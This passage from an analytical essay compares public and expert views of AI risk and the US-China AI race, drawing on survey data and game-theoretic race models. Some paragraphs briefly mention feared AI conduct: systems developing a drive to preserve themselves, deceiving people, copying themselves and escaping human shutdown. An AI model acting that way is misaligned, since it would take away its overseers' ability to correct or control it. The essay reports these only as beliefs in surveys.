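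Petrova (2026) points out in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the survey dates from early 2023, when ChatGPT was new and news coverage was surging. But a second study found much the same in another country. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 396 registered US voters and 118 researchers who had published machine-learning papers. Each rated how likely 18 harms were "in the next decade or two" and how much damage they would do. The voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and they saw existential risks in particular as more likely. Voters were also more willing to slow or pause AI development, while more of the experts wanted to maintain or accelerate it.

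American voters rated AI misuse as more likely than experts did, while the German public rated it as less likely than experts did. These findings may not conflict, because the two studies asked different questions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about major cyberattacks and terrorist attacks with biological weapons or autonomous drones. Brauner and colleagues asked whether criminals would misuse AI at all, which would include faking a voice on the phone. Experts may well think minor misuse is certain and mass murder unlikely.

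The American voters and experts in this study agreed on the order of the risks, although the average voter was more worried than the average expert. Both groups rated civilizational collapse and similar outcomes as much less likely than economic disruption or loss of privacy, but much more damaging.

The German data also provide limited evidence of how people weigh danger against benefit. When Brauner and colleagues predicted each person's overall verdict on AI from the risks and benefits that person saw, benefits counted about 3.2 times as much as risks among experts and about twice as much among the public. But when they compared the 71 statements instead of the people, risk had about the same weight in both groups. The benefits were also those of useful technology, whereas *W* in the two-state model is the gain from beating a rival.

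### Experts who disagree with one another

The "experts" in these comparisons are the researchers who replied to an email. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote to 8,000 researchers and heard from about 1.5 percent of them, and they acknowledge that the unusually worried or the unusually relaxed may have been more likely to reply. This matters because experts differ so widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers it effectively zero.

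To find out what explains such differences, Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The rest saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

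Expert opinion divides partly by occupation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the claim that we can always turn AI off, against 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. On the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, the averages were 1.57, 3.27 and 3.57 respectively. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship program, so the exact figures mean little. Still, a German layperson who expects AI to escape human control disagrees with the average German expert but would agree with many safety researchers.

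Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about safety research. Sixty-three percent of the sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term, which refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. He concludes that explaining such concepts would be a good start for communication about safety. Doing so may help, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and a single survey cannot show how much knowledge increases concern and how much concern leads people to learn.

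Knowing that an expert is concerned about catastrophic risks tells us little about their *p*. Seventy-seven percent of these experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, and 43 percent agreed that the risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone who puts the risk at 2 percent can think it deserves serious work and also think that colleagues who say 50 percent are exaggerating.

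### From an answer to a probability

The formulas in the two-state model require a numerical value for *p*, which an answer like "somewhat likely" doesn't provide. If the race becomes a stag hunt once *p* passes 10 percent, a respondent who means 5 percent by "somewhat likely" and one who means 30 percent are in different games, even though they gave the same answer. Assigning 20 percent to everyone who chose that answer wouldn't solve the problem, because it would erase the differences between respondents, which are what matter.

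"Somewhat concerned" is even worse, because concern depends on both how likely an outcome is (*p*) and how bad it would be (*D*). A mother who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent may be very concerned because her children would die, and a man who puts it at 30 percent may be unconcerned because he expects it long after his own death.

The share of people who hold a belief does not measure the strength of that belief. For example, 27 percent of voters think extinction is likely, but this does not mean that voters put its probability at 27 percent. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 55 percent picked nuclear war. A respondent who thought nuclear war had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity would have picked it if they thought every other cause was less likely.

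Asking for a number solves some of these problems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave respondents a slider that started at 0 percent and moved in one-point steps up to 100. This works well enough for risks that people consider moderately likely, but someone who puts extinction at one in a thousand must either leave the slider at 0 or move it to 1 percent, which is ten times her estimate. If she thinks catastrophe is 999 times as bad as winning is good, her threshold in the two-state model is 0.1 percent, and the slider cannot show whether her estimate is above or below it. A slider left at 0 may also mean that the respondent skipped the question.

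Averaging makes survey estimates of small probabilities even less reliable. Suppose 95 people out of 100 answer 0, and the other five answer 50 percent because they have no idea and it feels like the neutral choice. The mean is 2.5 percent, which nobody in the sample believes. The median is 0, and it would still be 0 if those five people were seriously worried.

Slider answers are also hard to compare with *p*, because they give the chance that AI leads to human extinction within a decade or two, while *p* is the risk if someone builds superintelligence. One respondent might see a 10 percent chance that anyone will build it in that time and a 50 percent chance of disaster if they do. Another might be certain that someone will build it in that time and put the risk of disaster at 5 percent. Leaving other routes to extinction aside, both should set the slider to 5. With the same 10 percent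 threshold, however, the first is thinking about a stag hunt and the second about a prisoner's dilemma. For the same reason, people who expect slow progress can give a low answer to the survey question and still believe that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous.

Some surveys have respondents choose from a few fixed probabilities. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) asked elected officials how likely their local government was to face decisions about AI, with 0, 10, 25, 75, 90 and 100 percent as the options. These options are adequate for that question, but in a question about catastrophe, someone who believes the risk is 3 percent would have to choose 0 or 10 percent.

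Another approach is to have people spread their probability over several outcomes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI. For the risks they knew about, they estimated the probability of each of five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carry on as they are. Their highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

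These figures look far more alarming than most estimates of extinction, largely because of how catastrophe was defined. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can do that much damage in dollars. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030. The answer format may also have raised the figures. An expert who had no idea and divided her probability evenly among the five severity levels would put 20 percent on the worst one. The experts' average severity for the top risks was about 3.5, compared with 3 for an even split, but some of the probability they put on the worst level may still come from the number of levels. The probabilities for the 18 risks also can't be added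 together, because a single disaster could belong to several of them.

### The stories behind the numbers

Two people with the same *p* may have different chains of events in mind, and would then change their minds for different reasons. Risk researchers use mental-models interviews to draw out these chains. They first work with experts to make a diagram in which arrows connect each cause to its effects. An interviewer then asks laypeople open questions, such as what they know about the danger and how it might come about, and follows up only on what they mention, so as not to plant ideas. The researchers mark each statement on the experts' diagram to see which links people leave out, get wrong, or add. A larger survey can then measure how common each belief is.

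An expert's diagram of AI risk might run from competition between developers to shortened testing, to a system with unintended goals, to people's failure to shut it down. Ratings like those in the German study cannot show whether laypeople have any of these links in mind. Petrova describes that study as mapping mental models, but it recorded how people felt about each outcome, not what they thought would lead to it. The comparison below is therefore pieced together from polls, press interviews and the Delphi study.

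Some people get from films the idea that AI could end in catastrophe, but little sense of how that would happen. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *Terminator* to the Associated Press, "where the robots came back and killed everybody," and added that people relate to that. He did not say why the robots would do it, but he worried most about self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock and taking his job.

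The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Experts also worry about the economy, but more about wealth inequality than jobs. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked the public and a group of experts about AI's effects by 2040. Fifty-five percent of the public and 43 percent of the experts expected AI to do more harm than good to employment. For wealth inequality, 37 percent of the public and 70 percent of the experts expected more harm than good. The experts were not a scientific sample, but the difference is large, and the Delphi panel also ranked the concentration of power and wealth among the most severe risks.

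Laypeople and experts both see misuse as a risk, but they have different kinds in mind. In YouGov's open-ended interviews in the United Kingdom, 32 percent of people raised misuse and online harms, which included scams, fraud and deepfakes. The Delphi experts described cheaper malware, autonomous weapons and biological or chemical attacks. American voters may connect smaller and larger harms more than experts do. In the data of Gruetzemacher and colleagues, voters who thought misuse likely also tended to think political and economic harms likely, and those who expected political and economic harms tended to expect catastrophe. The experts mostly treated these risks as separate. The correlations among voters suggest that they think one harm leads to another, but could also arise because some voters are pessimistic about everything.

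About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Laypeople and experts sound most alike when they describe loss of control, though this may also be where they differ most in what they mean. The Delphi panel's category of dangerous capabilities covers what a system would need to cause mass harm, including deception, skill at cyberattacks and the ability to copy itself. A layperson who fears losing control may be imagining any of these, a robot from a film, or a bank's loan software whose decisions nobody can contest.

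Some unease about AI does not depend on how likely people think catastrophe is. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 59.4 percent of Americans at least somewhat agree that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed." Someone who objects on those grounds could oppose superintelligence even if the probability of catastrophe were zero, and evidence that it was safe would not change her mind.

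The Delphi experts also treated the race itself as a cause of harm. They rated competition between developers or states as severe as dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons, and put its chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 percent. They estimated that practical, cost-effective precautions would lower this to about 7 percent, one of the largest drops in the study. Armstrong and colleagues also linked competition to harm in their model, where teams that compete harder take fewer precautions. No similar link appears in the lay accounts above, though the polls seldom gave people a chance to mention it. Someone who doesn't make this link would treat *p* as a fixed property of the technology and think that a country that speeds up changes only who gets there first.

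## What people believe about the rival

A country deciding whether to speed up has to judge how close its rival is, what the rival wants and what it will do next. The two-state model reduces most of this to *b*, the probability a state assigns to its rival's restraint. Pollsters rarely ask Americans to estimate anything like *b* and more often ask them who is ahead.

### Who is ahead

Americans are three times as likely to say China is more advanced in AI as to say the United States is. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults in June.

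| Percent who say … | US ahead | About equal | China ahead | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 12 | 18 | 36 | 33 |
| Men | 18 | 22 | 31 | 29 |
| Women | 7 | 14 | 41 | 37 |
| Republicans and leaners | 17 | 20 | 30 | 33 |
| Democrats and leaners | 9 | 16 | 43 | 32 |
| Chatbot users | 16 | 20 | 36 | 28 |
| Non-users | 9 | 16 | 36 | 38 |

Chatbot users and non-users are equally likely to say China is ahead. Users are more likely to name the United States, because fewer of them are unsure. Republicans are less likely than Democrats to think China leads, even though they are more likely to consider American leadership important.

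Whether the 36 percent are wrong depends on what they mean by "advanced." American companies have made most of the models that score highest on general tests, so the 36 percent are wrong by that measure. Someone thinking of factory robots or the number of published papers could defend the answer.

In 2018, Americans rated Chinese AI research at least as highly as their own country's. In the survey behind *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, each respondent rated either the United States or China against other industrialized countries. Of those asked about the United States, 46 percent rated its research above average or the best in the world, and 52 percent of those asked about China said the same of Chinese research. Experts at the time saw a clear American lead. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI, had put China's capability at about half of America's, and at a major AI conference in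 2017, 34 percent of presenters had American affiliations and 23 percent had Chinese ones.

The low rating may have little to do with AI. In an earlier survey cited there, 45 percent of scientists but only 15 percent of the public called American scientific achievements the best in the world. The 2018 and 2026 results can't show a trend, because respondents rated one country in one survey and compared two in the other.

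Americans are not confident about the future either. In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organization concerned with technological rivalry, just 15 percent were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) contrasts this with the space race, when nearly half of Americans thought their country was ahead of Russia. The comparison is a little unfair, because someone can think their country is ahead today without being confident about the next ten years.

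### What a mistake about the lead would do

Being wrong about who leads matters if leaders and laggards should make different choices. The models imply that they often should, but differ on whether the leader or the laggard has more reason to race.

The two-state model gave two builders an even chance of finishing first. Let *q* instead be state A's chance of finishing first when both build, and keep *L* = *W*. Holding back is then at least as good for A as building when

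*b* ≥ 2*q*(1 − *p*)*W* / [*pD* + (2*q* − 1)(1 − *p*)*W*].

With *D* = 9*W* and *p* = 0.2, an evenly matched state needs to be 44 percent confident of its rival's restraint, as before. A state that would win three races out of four needs to be 55 percent confident, and one that would win only one in four needs to be 29 percent confident. The weaker state needs less confidence because it would probably lose the race anyway, so it gives up less by staying out.

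Suppose the United States has a 75 percent chance of winning a race against China, but its officials think the chance is 25 percent, and they put the chance of Chinese restraint at 40 percent. The officials hold back, though they would build if they knew the United States was ahead. In this model, wrongly believing that China is ahead makes Americans more cautious.

Politicians usually argue the opposite, that a country must hurry if it has fallen behind. The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues supports this argument in some cases. When a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, and one state has the large lead described earlier, the leader pauses and the laggard races. A leader that mistook itself for the laggard would therefore race when it should have paused. If both states thought they were behind, both would race, each expecting the other to pause. The two models give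 different results because only in the moratorium model can a leader that pauses alone still win.

The size of the gap also matters. Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader cuts its precautions when it learns that a rival is close behind. Pew's question does not distinguish respondents who think China is a month ahead from those who think it is five years ahead, although the formula above would lead to very different recommendations for the two groups.

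### What people expect China to do

The 2018 survey came closer to measuring *b*. Respondents considered three of five problems in governing AI and said how likely it was that the United States and China "can cooperate" on each. The average answer ranged from 40 percent for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties to 48 percent for making AI systems share human values.

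Some of these averages are above the 44 percent that an evenly matched state needed in the earlier calculation, and some are below it, but that threshold comes from invented payoffs. Cooperation is also broader than restraint, since two governments can cooperate by funding joint research while both keep racing.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an informal pilot with 42 participants, suggests that this difference could be large. The control group gave a 39 percent chance that the two countries would agree within 100 years not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons, but only a 13 percent chance to a mutual pause. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but someone can clearly expect cooperation on weapons without expecting China to stop building AI.

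Experts have no agreed value for *b* either. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, by Yoder and Haynes, describes offensive realists as thinking that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions, which amounts to setting *b* near zero. Their opponents think a state with good intentions can prove them with a gesture that sacrifices enough to be believed but not too much to risk. Some theorists therefore support Americans who expect China to race no matter what, while others support those who think a first step toward restraint might be worth trying.

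### Fear or ambition

A state's expectations of its rival depend partly on why it thinks the rival is racing. The political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. In *Fear Factor* (2024), he notes that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it by building up military advantages and showing resolve. The same measures can make an insecure state arm itself out of fear. In the two-state model, a greedy rival has a large *W* and may build regardless of what others do. An insecure rival has a small *W* and a large *L*, so it would rather nobody built but dreads being the only one to stop.

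Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500, and found a noticeable range of views on China. Many participants nevertheless saw some groupthink in Washington, or what they called "hawkflation."

Several habits of thought can lead people to mistake a rival's fear for greed. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, reviews research showing that American observers tend to explain behavior by a person's character, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of influences. An American with this habit may see a new Chinese data center as a sign of ambition, without asking whether American limits on chip exports gave China a reason to build it. These differences are group averages, though, and Abbe applies findings about how people judge other people to how they judge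 states.

Feeling powerful may also make people see more threat. *The Damocles Delusion* reports experimental evidence from the United States that people perceive more threat when their country's power is rising than when it is declining. In American Cold War documents, a stronger sense of US power went with a stronger sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. If the same is true of AI, the 12 percent who think the United States leads could be more afraid of China than the 36 percent who think it trails. Pew's report on the race doesn't cover how threatening respondents find China, so it can't show whether this is so.

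In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Mark Bell and Kai Quek (2025) examined whether such fears can be calmed. They ran parallel survey experiments with the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They measured whether people perceived threats in the way the security dilemma predicts, and they prompted respondents to consider four things that theorists expect to help.

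The experimenters used several considerations that might make a rival seem less threatening, but none readily reduced the sense of threat. One was whether people can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbors. Another was trade, which makes a conflict expensive for both sides. A third was nuclear weapons, which make a country so dangerous to attack that it has less to fear from a rival's other gains. The last was that each side's fear feeds the other's.

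This result could have several explanations. Respondents may have been worried about what the rival wants, whereas weapons, trade and nuclear deterrence affect what it can do or how much a war would hurt it. The point about reciprocal fear does concern motives, but someone who is sure the other country is greedy can reject it. A reminder in a survey may also be too weak to outweigh years of news coverage. An inspection or a treaty might have more effect, so the experiment is better evidence about messages than about agreements.

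In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) found that considering the rival's perspective, as is often suggested, changed which policies respondents in both countries preferred, but often led them to favor escalation. In a summary of the same experiment, Quek says the exercise can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat.

Prior beliefs about the adversary seem to decide whether taking its perspective makes people more or less conciliatory. An American who thinks China is arming out of fear might imagine how US warships look from the Chinese coast and conclude that the US should offer some reassurance. Another, who thinks China wants to dominate Asia, might do the same exercise and imagine a government waiting for a sign of weakness. Each would end up surer of what they already believed. This experiment and Bell and Quek's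 both studied military rivalry, not AI, so applying their results to an AI race is an inference.

People can also try to take another person's perspective and get it wrong. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) asked some of her 839 American participants why they felt threatened by climate change or illegal immigration, and asked others to guess what people concerned about the issue would say. The guesses were better than chance only among participants who thought the issue was about as dangerous as the concerned group did. This similarity in perceived danger mattered more than a shared party or ideology.

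If this carries over to AI, people's estimates of *p* will affect how well they can judge *b*, though the race models treat the two as separate numbers. An American official who thinks catastrophe is far-fetched would struggle to guess why a Chinese official might fear it, and could underestimate the chance that China would stop for its own sake. But Landau-Wells studied Americans guessing about other Americans with no rivalry involved, and guessing about an adversary is presumably harder.

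Perspective-taking worked better when the subject was an agreement rather than a military move. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* found, in three waves of an experiment with 6,292 respondents, that prompting people to consider another country's point of view modestly raised their support for international cooperation. The effect did not depend on whether the issue was climate change or nuclear nonproliferation, or whether the partner was China or India, but it came entirely from people with weak attachments to a party. How people would respond to the same exercise about superintelligence may depend on whether they see it more as a weapon or as a shared hazard like climate change.

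### Zero-sum thinking

Zero-sum thinking is the belief that one side's gain must be the other side's loss. It fits part of an AI race, since only one state can finish first, but not a catastrophe in which both lose. Abbe reports that Western observers tend to treat negotiations as dividing a fixed pie, so they overlook deals that would help everyone, which makes conflicts harder to resolve.

The two-state model can show what such an attitude does to someone's judgment of a shared danger. Suppose a person takes her own country's result and subtracts a fraction *k* of the rival's. At *k* = 0 she cares only about her own country. At *k* = 1 she cares only about the difference between the two. The race is a stag hunt for her when

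*p* > (1 + *k*)*W* / [(1 + *k*)*W* + (1 − *k*)*D*].

With *D* = 9*W*, the threshold is still 10 percent at *k* = 0, but it rises to 25 percent at *k* = 0.5, 50 percent at *k* = 0.8, and 100 percent at *k* = 1. At *k* = 1, a catastrophe in which each country loses *D* does not count against racing, because it leaves the difference between them at zero. A person with *k* = 1 could therefore agree with the most worried researchers about the danger and still want to race, and telling her that *p* is high would not change her mind.

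Few people seem to be that extreme. During the US–China trade war, Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, tested how people judged trade policies that helped or hurt each side. When both countries gained, people wanted their own to gain more. When the rival was losing, concern for it offset this wish, whereas people with *k* close to 1 would have welcomed the loss.

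People may care more about their country's relative position when power is shifting. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022), in *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, ran parallel surveys in both countries and link the current trade tensions to citizens' growing concern about unequal gains. So an American who thinks China is overtaking the United States in AI might care more about the gap than one who thinks the US lead is safe. But losing some export income is very different from losing a contest over superintelligence, and neither study shows how much weight people would give to the rival's result in such a contest.

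A person who cares only about her own country can also think in zero-sum terms because she is mistaken about what is possible. She may assume that any pause China accepts must favor China. One well-known form of this mistake is reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of an offer because the other side made it. In three large experiments, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups are as susceptible as individuals to this and similar biases, so discussing a Chinese proposal in committee would not necessarily help. In principle, this mistake is easier to correct than a desire to stay ahead, because evidence about what each side gives up is directly relevant to it.

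### The view from China

A stag hunt needs trust on both sides, so what Chinese people believe about the United States matters just as much. The experiments described above suggest that they believe the worst more readily than Americans do. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found that security-dilemma thinking was especially pronounced among their Chinese respondents. Abbe concludes that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, though the gap may be narrowing as American views worsen. This seems at odds with research Abbe reviews showing that East Asians are more flexible in adopting other points of view. Perhaps people who readily imagine how an opponent thinks also readily imagine that the opponent is hostile.

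Chinese respondents may also differ from Americans in what they think loyalty to their country requires. Parallel surveys in *What is a Patriot?* (Quek, Yeung and Wang, 2024) found that most Chinese respondents, and about a third of Americans, understood patriotism as nationalism. In both countries, those who did tended to be more hawkish.

These surveys asked about security, trade and national feeling. The researchers who surveyed Americans in 2018 said they planned to ask Chinese respondents about cooperation on AI, which would have allowed a direct comparison. Without that comparison, the Chinese side of *b* has to be inferred from other disputes, and this evidence does not show whether the Chinese public thinks its country is winning the AI race or would want to stop it.

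The Chinese government, not the public, would make the decision, but it might worry about looking weak. In *Win-Win Deescalation*, a study conducted during the trade war, Quek and Koo (2024) found that the Chinese government could reduce the public cost of backing down by presenting the outcome as a win. If the United States also claimed a win, this could undermine the Chinese effort, even when the United States was the one that had backed down. An American president who presented a mutual pause at home as a victory over China could therefore make it harder for China's leaders to accept.

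Pressure from abroad can have the same effect. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, Quek and Johnston (*Can China Back Down?*, 2018) asked respondents about a leader who makes concessions in a territorial crisis. Respondents approved more of a leader who accepted United Nations mediation or said conflict would harm China's development than of one who simply conceded. They approved less of a leader who gave way to American military threats, especially if they were nationalists or hawks.

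## Whether people see winning and caution as a choice

Racing and restraint are alternatives in the two-state model and most of the others, but pollsters who ask Americans about both often find that most want the United States to be ahead in AI and also want safety rules that would slow it down.

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 79 percent of adults said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep its rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while only 9 percent preferred going as fast as possible with fewer rules. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59 percent must have endorsed both goals.

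Older Americans care most about winning, and they also seem to be the most cautious. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 56 percent of people aged 65 and over call it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. That same month, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates more cautious AI development, asked likely voters whether the government should focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly or on reviewing advanced models before release. Voters aged 65 and over chose review by 78 percent to 9, and those aged 18 to 34 chose it by 55 to 28 (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026). If people saw the two goals as opposites, the age group that cares most about winning should have supported review the least. However, the two polls used different samples, and a pattern across age groups may not hold for individuals.

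None of these pollsters had respondents play a formal game, so any comparison with the race models is an inference from their answers.

### The 2018 experiment

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* tested whether reading about the dangers of an arms race would lead people to treat racing and cooperating as alternatives. All 2,000 American respondents read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning, with the United States and China both spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda, and command and control. About a quarter, the control group, read nothing more. The rest each read one of three further texts. GovAI, an AI governance research group then at the University of Oxford, reproduces these texts in its *Appendix B*.

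The nationalist text said that some military and industry leaders wanted far more investment to stay ahead of China, and quoted a leaked memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project. The war-risks text warned that both countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not understand or control, and that cyber and nuclear weapons might then escalate a conflict automatically. It ended with Elon Musk's claim that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity text repeated this warning word for word but ended instead with Stephen Hawking's statement that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization and that, with proper management, researchers could "create AI for the good of the world."

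Everyone then rated their agreement with two statements, shown in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table shows the percentages who agreed and disagreed, combining the "strongly" and "somewhat" answers.

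| Text | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49 | 14 | 49 | 16 |
| Nationalist | 48 | 17 | 46 | 19 |
| War risks | 46 | 20 | 50 | 16 |
| Common humanity | 50 | 13 | 51 | 15 |

The texts had little effect on people's answers. The call for more investment did not increase support for investment, and only the war-risks text had a statistically significant effect on either statement. The researchers report that it lowered agreement with military investment by 27 percent, but the share who agreed fell by only three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose by six. If the answers are scored from 2 for "strongly agree" to −2 for "strongly disagree," leaving out people who said they didn't know, the average falls from about 0.62 to 0.43. The 27 percent is presumably a relative drop in a score like this one.

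Even this effect may not be real. The common-humanity group read the same warning about accidents and escalation, and its support for investment did not fall. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending canceled out the fear. The result may also have been luck. Three texts and two statements make six comparisons, and if no text had any effect, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5 percent test.

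The correlation between agreeing to invest and agreeing to cooperate was −0.05. It would have been −1 if agreement with one statement had fallen in exact proportion as agreement with the other rose, and 0 if the two answers were unrelated. In GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation was −0.06 in the control group, −0.03 after the nationalist text, −0.12 after the war-risks text and −0.01 after the common-humanity text. People who read about war were therefore a little more likely to treat the policies as alternatives, but even among them, one answer accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in the other.

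A correlation near zero doesn't prove that nobody saw a trade-off. Suppose half of the respondents see a strict trade-off between the policies and always agree with one statement and disagree with the other, while the other half give the same answer to both out of habit. If each group is evenly divided over investment, the correlation is exactly zero.

The share of people who agreed with both statements would help answer this question, but the published figure is puzzling. According to the report, 29 percent of those who favored cooperation also favored investment. If the two answers were nearly unrelated, that figure should have been about half, since about half of the whole sample favored investment. The survey's data and code are public, according to Zhang and Dafoe's *Appendix A* (2019), so anyone could recalculate the figure.

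The two statements are also compatible. The examples of investment included research funding for universities, the examples of cooperation included common safety standards, and a country could fund both in the same budget. Respondents were not told that the goals conflicted, and those who agreed with both statements may have accepted some sacrifice of each goal without thinking they had to choose.

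### How important is "important"?

Polls that ask only about winning give results that look hard to reconcile. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 people that spring, in which 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 out of 10 and 37 percent rated it 10. A year later, Pew found that 43 percent considered it extremely or very important. In September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, AP-NORC found that slightly under half considered competing with China extremely or very important.

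Most of the difference could come from the cut-off each organization used. RAND published the full distribution of its ratings, and counting only ratings of 9 or 10 gives 44 percent, which is almost Pew's figure. Counting from 8 gives 56 percent, and counting from the midpoint of 5 gives 85 percent. Adding the 34 percent of Pew's respondents who said "somewhat important" raises Pew's figure to 77 percent, close to Gallup's 79. RAND labeled the top of its scale "critical to U.S. national interest," and 37 percent chose it, so the majority in its title includes many people who gave a lower rating.

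However, it is easy to choose cut-offs that make the polls match once the results are known, and no one knows whether a person who says "very important" would have given a 9 or a 7. The polls may agree by coincidence, since they come from different years and their questions differ, with competing with China being a less ambitious goal than leading the world.

A deeper limitation of rating scales is that people rate each goal separately, so they can rate several highly without choosing between them. In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten adults called human control of AI extremely or very important, but they didn't have to give up winning the race to say so. If everyone rated both goals, roughly a quarter or more gave both winning and human control one of the top two ratings. RAND says the public appears to agree that winning should be a top national priority, but a rating of winning alone can't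 show what people would put it ahead of.

RAND also asked a question that helps separate the winner's gain (*W*) from the loser's loss (*L*). When respondents rated how concerned they would be if China became the world leader, 38 percent answered 10 and 72 percent answered 6 or more, almost the same as for the importance of American leadership. But people who were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, while being no more or less concerned about China. RAND infers that many people value American leadership for the opportunities in the technology, and that worry about China has more to do with China than with AI. If so, learning about AI might raise people's estimates of *W* without changing their estimates of *L*. Alternatively, people who like technology may both use more of it and want their country to be good at it.

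### Statements that invite agreement

Polls that ask whether people agree with a statement can be distorted by acquiescence. Some people agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable, because they are being polite, have no firm view, or want to finish the survey. Suppose one person in five agrees with whatever the pollster puts forward, and the rest are split evenly between racing and caution. A statement in favor of racing then gets 60 percent agreement, from those 20 percent and half of the other 80. A statement in favor of caution gets the same, so each side can commission a poll that shows a majority for its view.

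Actual results look much like this. In the control group of the 2018 experiment, 49 percent agreed with investing in military AI and 14 percent disagreed, while 49 percent agreed with cooperating with China and 16 percent disagreed. In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute. Vox reported that 67 percent wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become, even though this risks American companies falling behind China, and 14 percent disagreed. Whichever goal the statement favored, at least three people agreed for each one who disagreed.

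*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) provides a better clue. American adults were given a list of arguments for staying in the lead and a list for responsible development, and they agreed with all of them about equally. Majorities also wanted the government to adopt ten different policies now, such as legal liability for AI companies and the tracking of data centers, but 60 percent agreed that it should move cautiously before making new laws. Someone could hold all of these views, but the survey would also produce these results if many respondents tended to agree with whatever they read.

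The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which covers the survey of likely voters mentioned above, shows the effect of adding an objection. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. When the same voters heard that critics thought government testing of advanced models could slow American AI development, 59 percent supported such testing. The questions concern different policies, so the objection can't explain the whole 23-point gap, but only the testing question included an argument against the policy.

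Pollsters can reduce the problem by reversing the statement for half the sample. If 60 percent of one half agree that the United States should race, and 60 percent of the other half agree that it should not, at least a fifth of the answers reflect something other than a view about racing.

### When people have to choose

Forced-choice questions prevent people from endorsing both winning and caution, but they don't settle what Americans prefer, because the results vary more than the ratings do.

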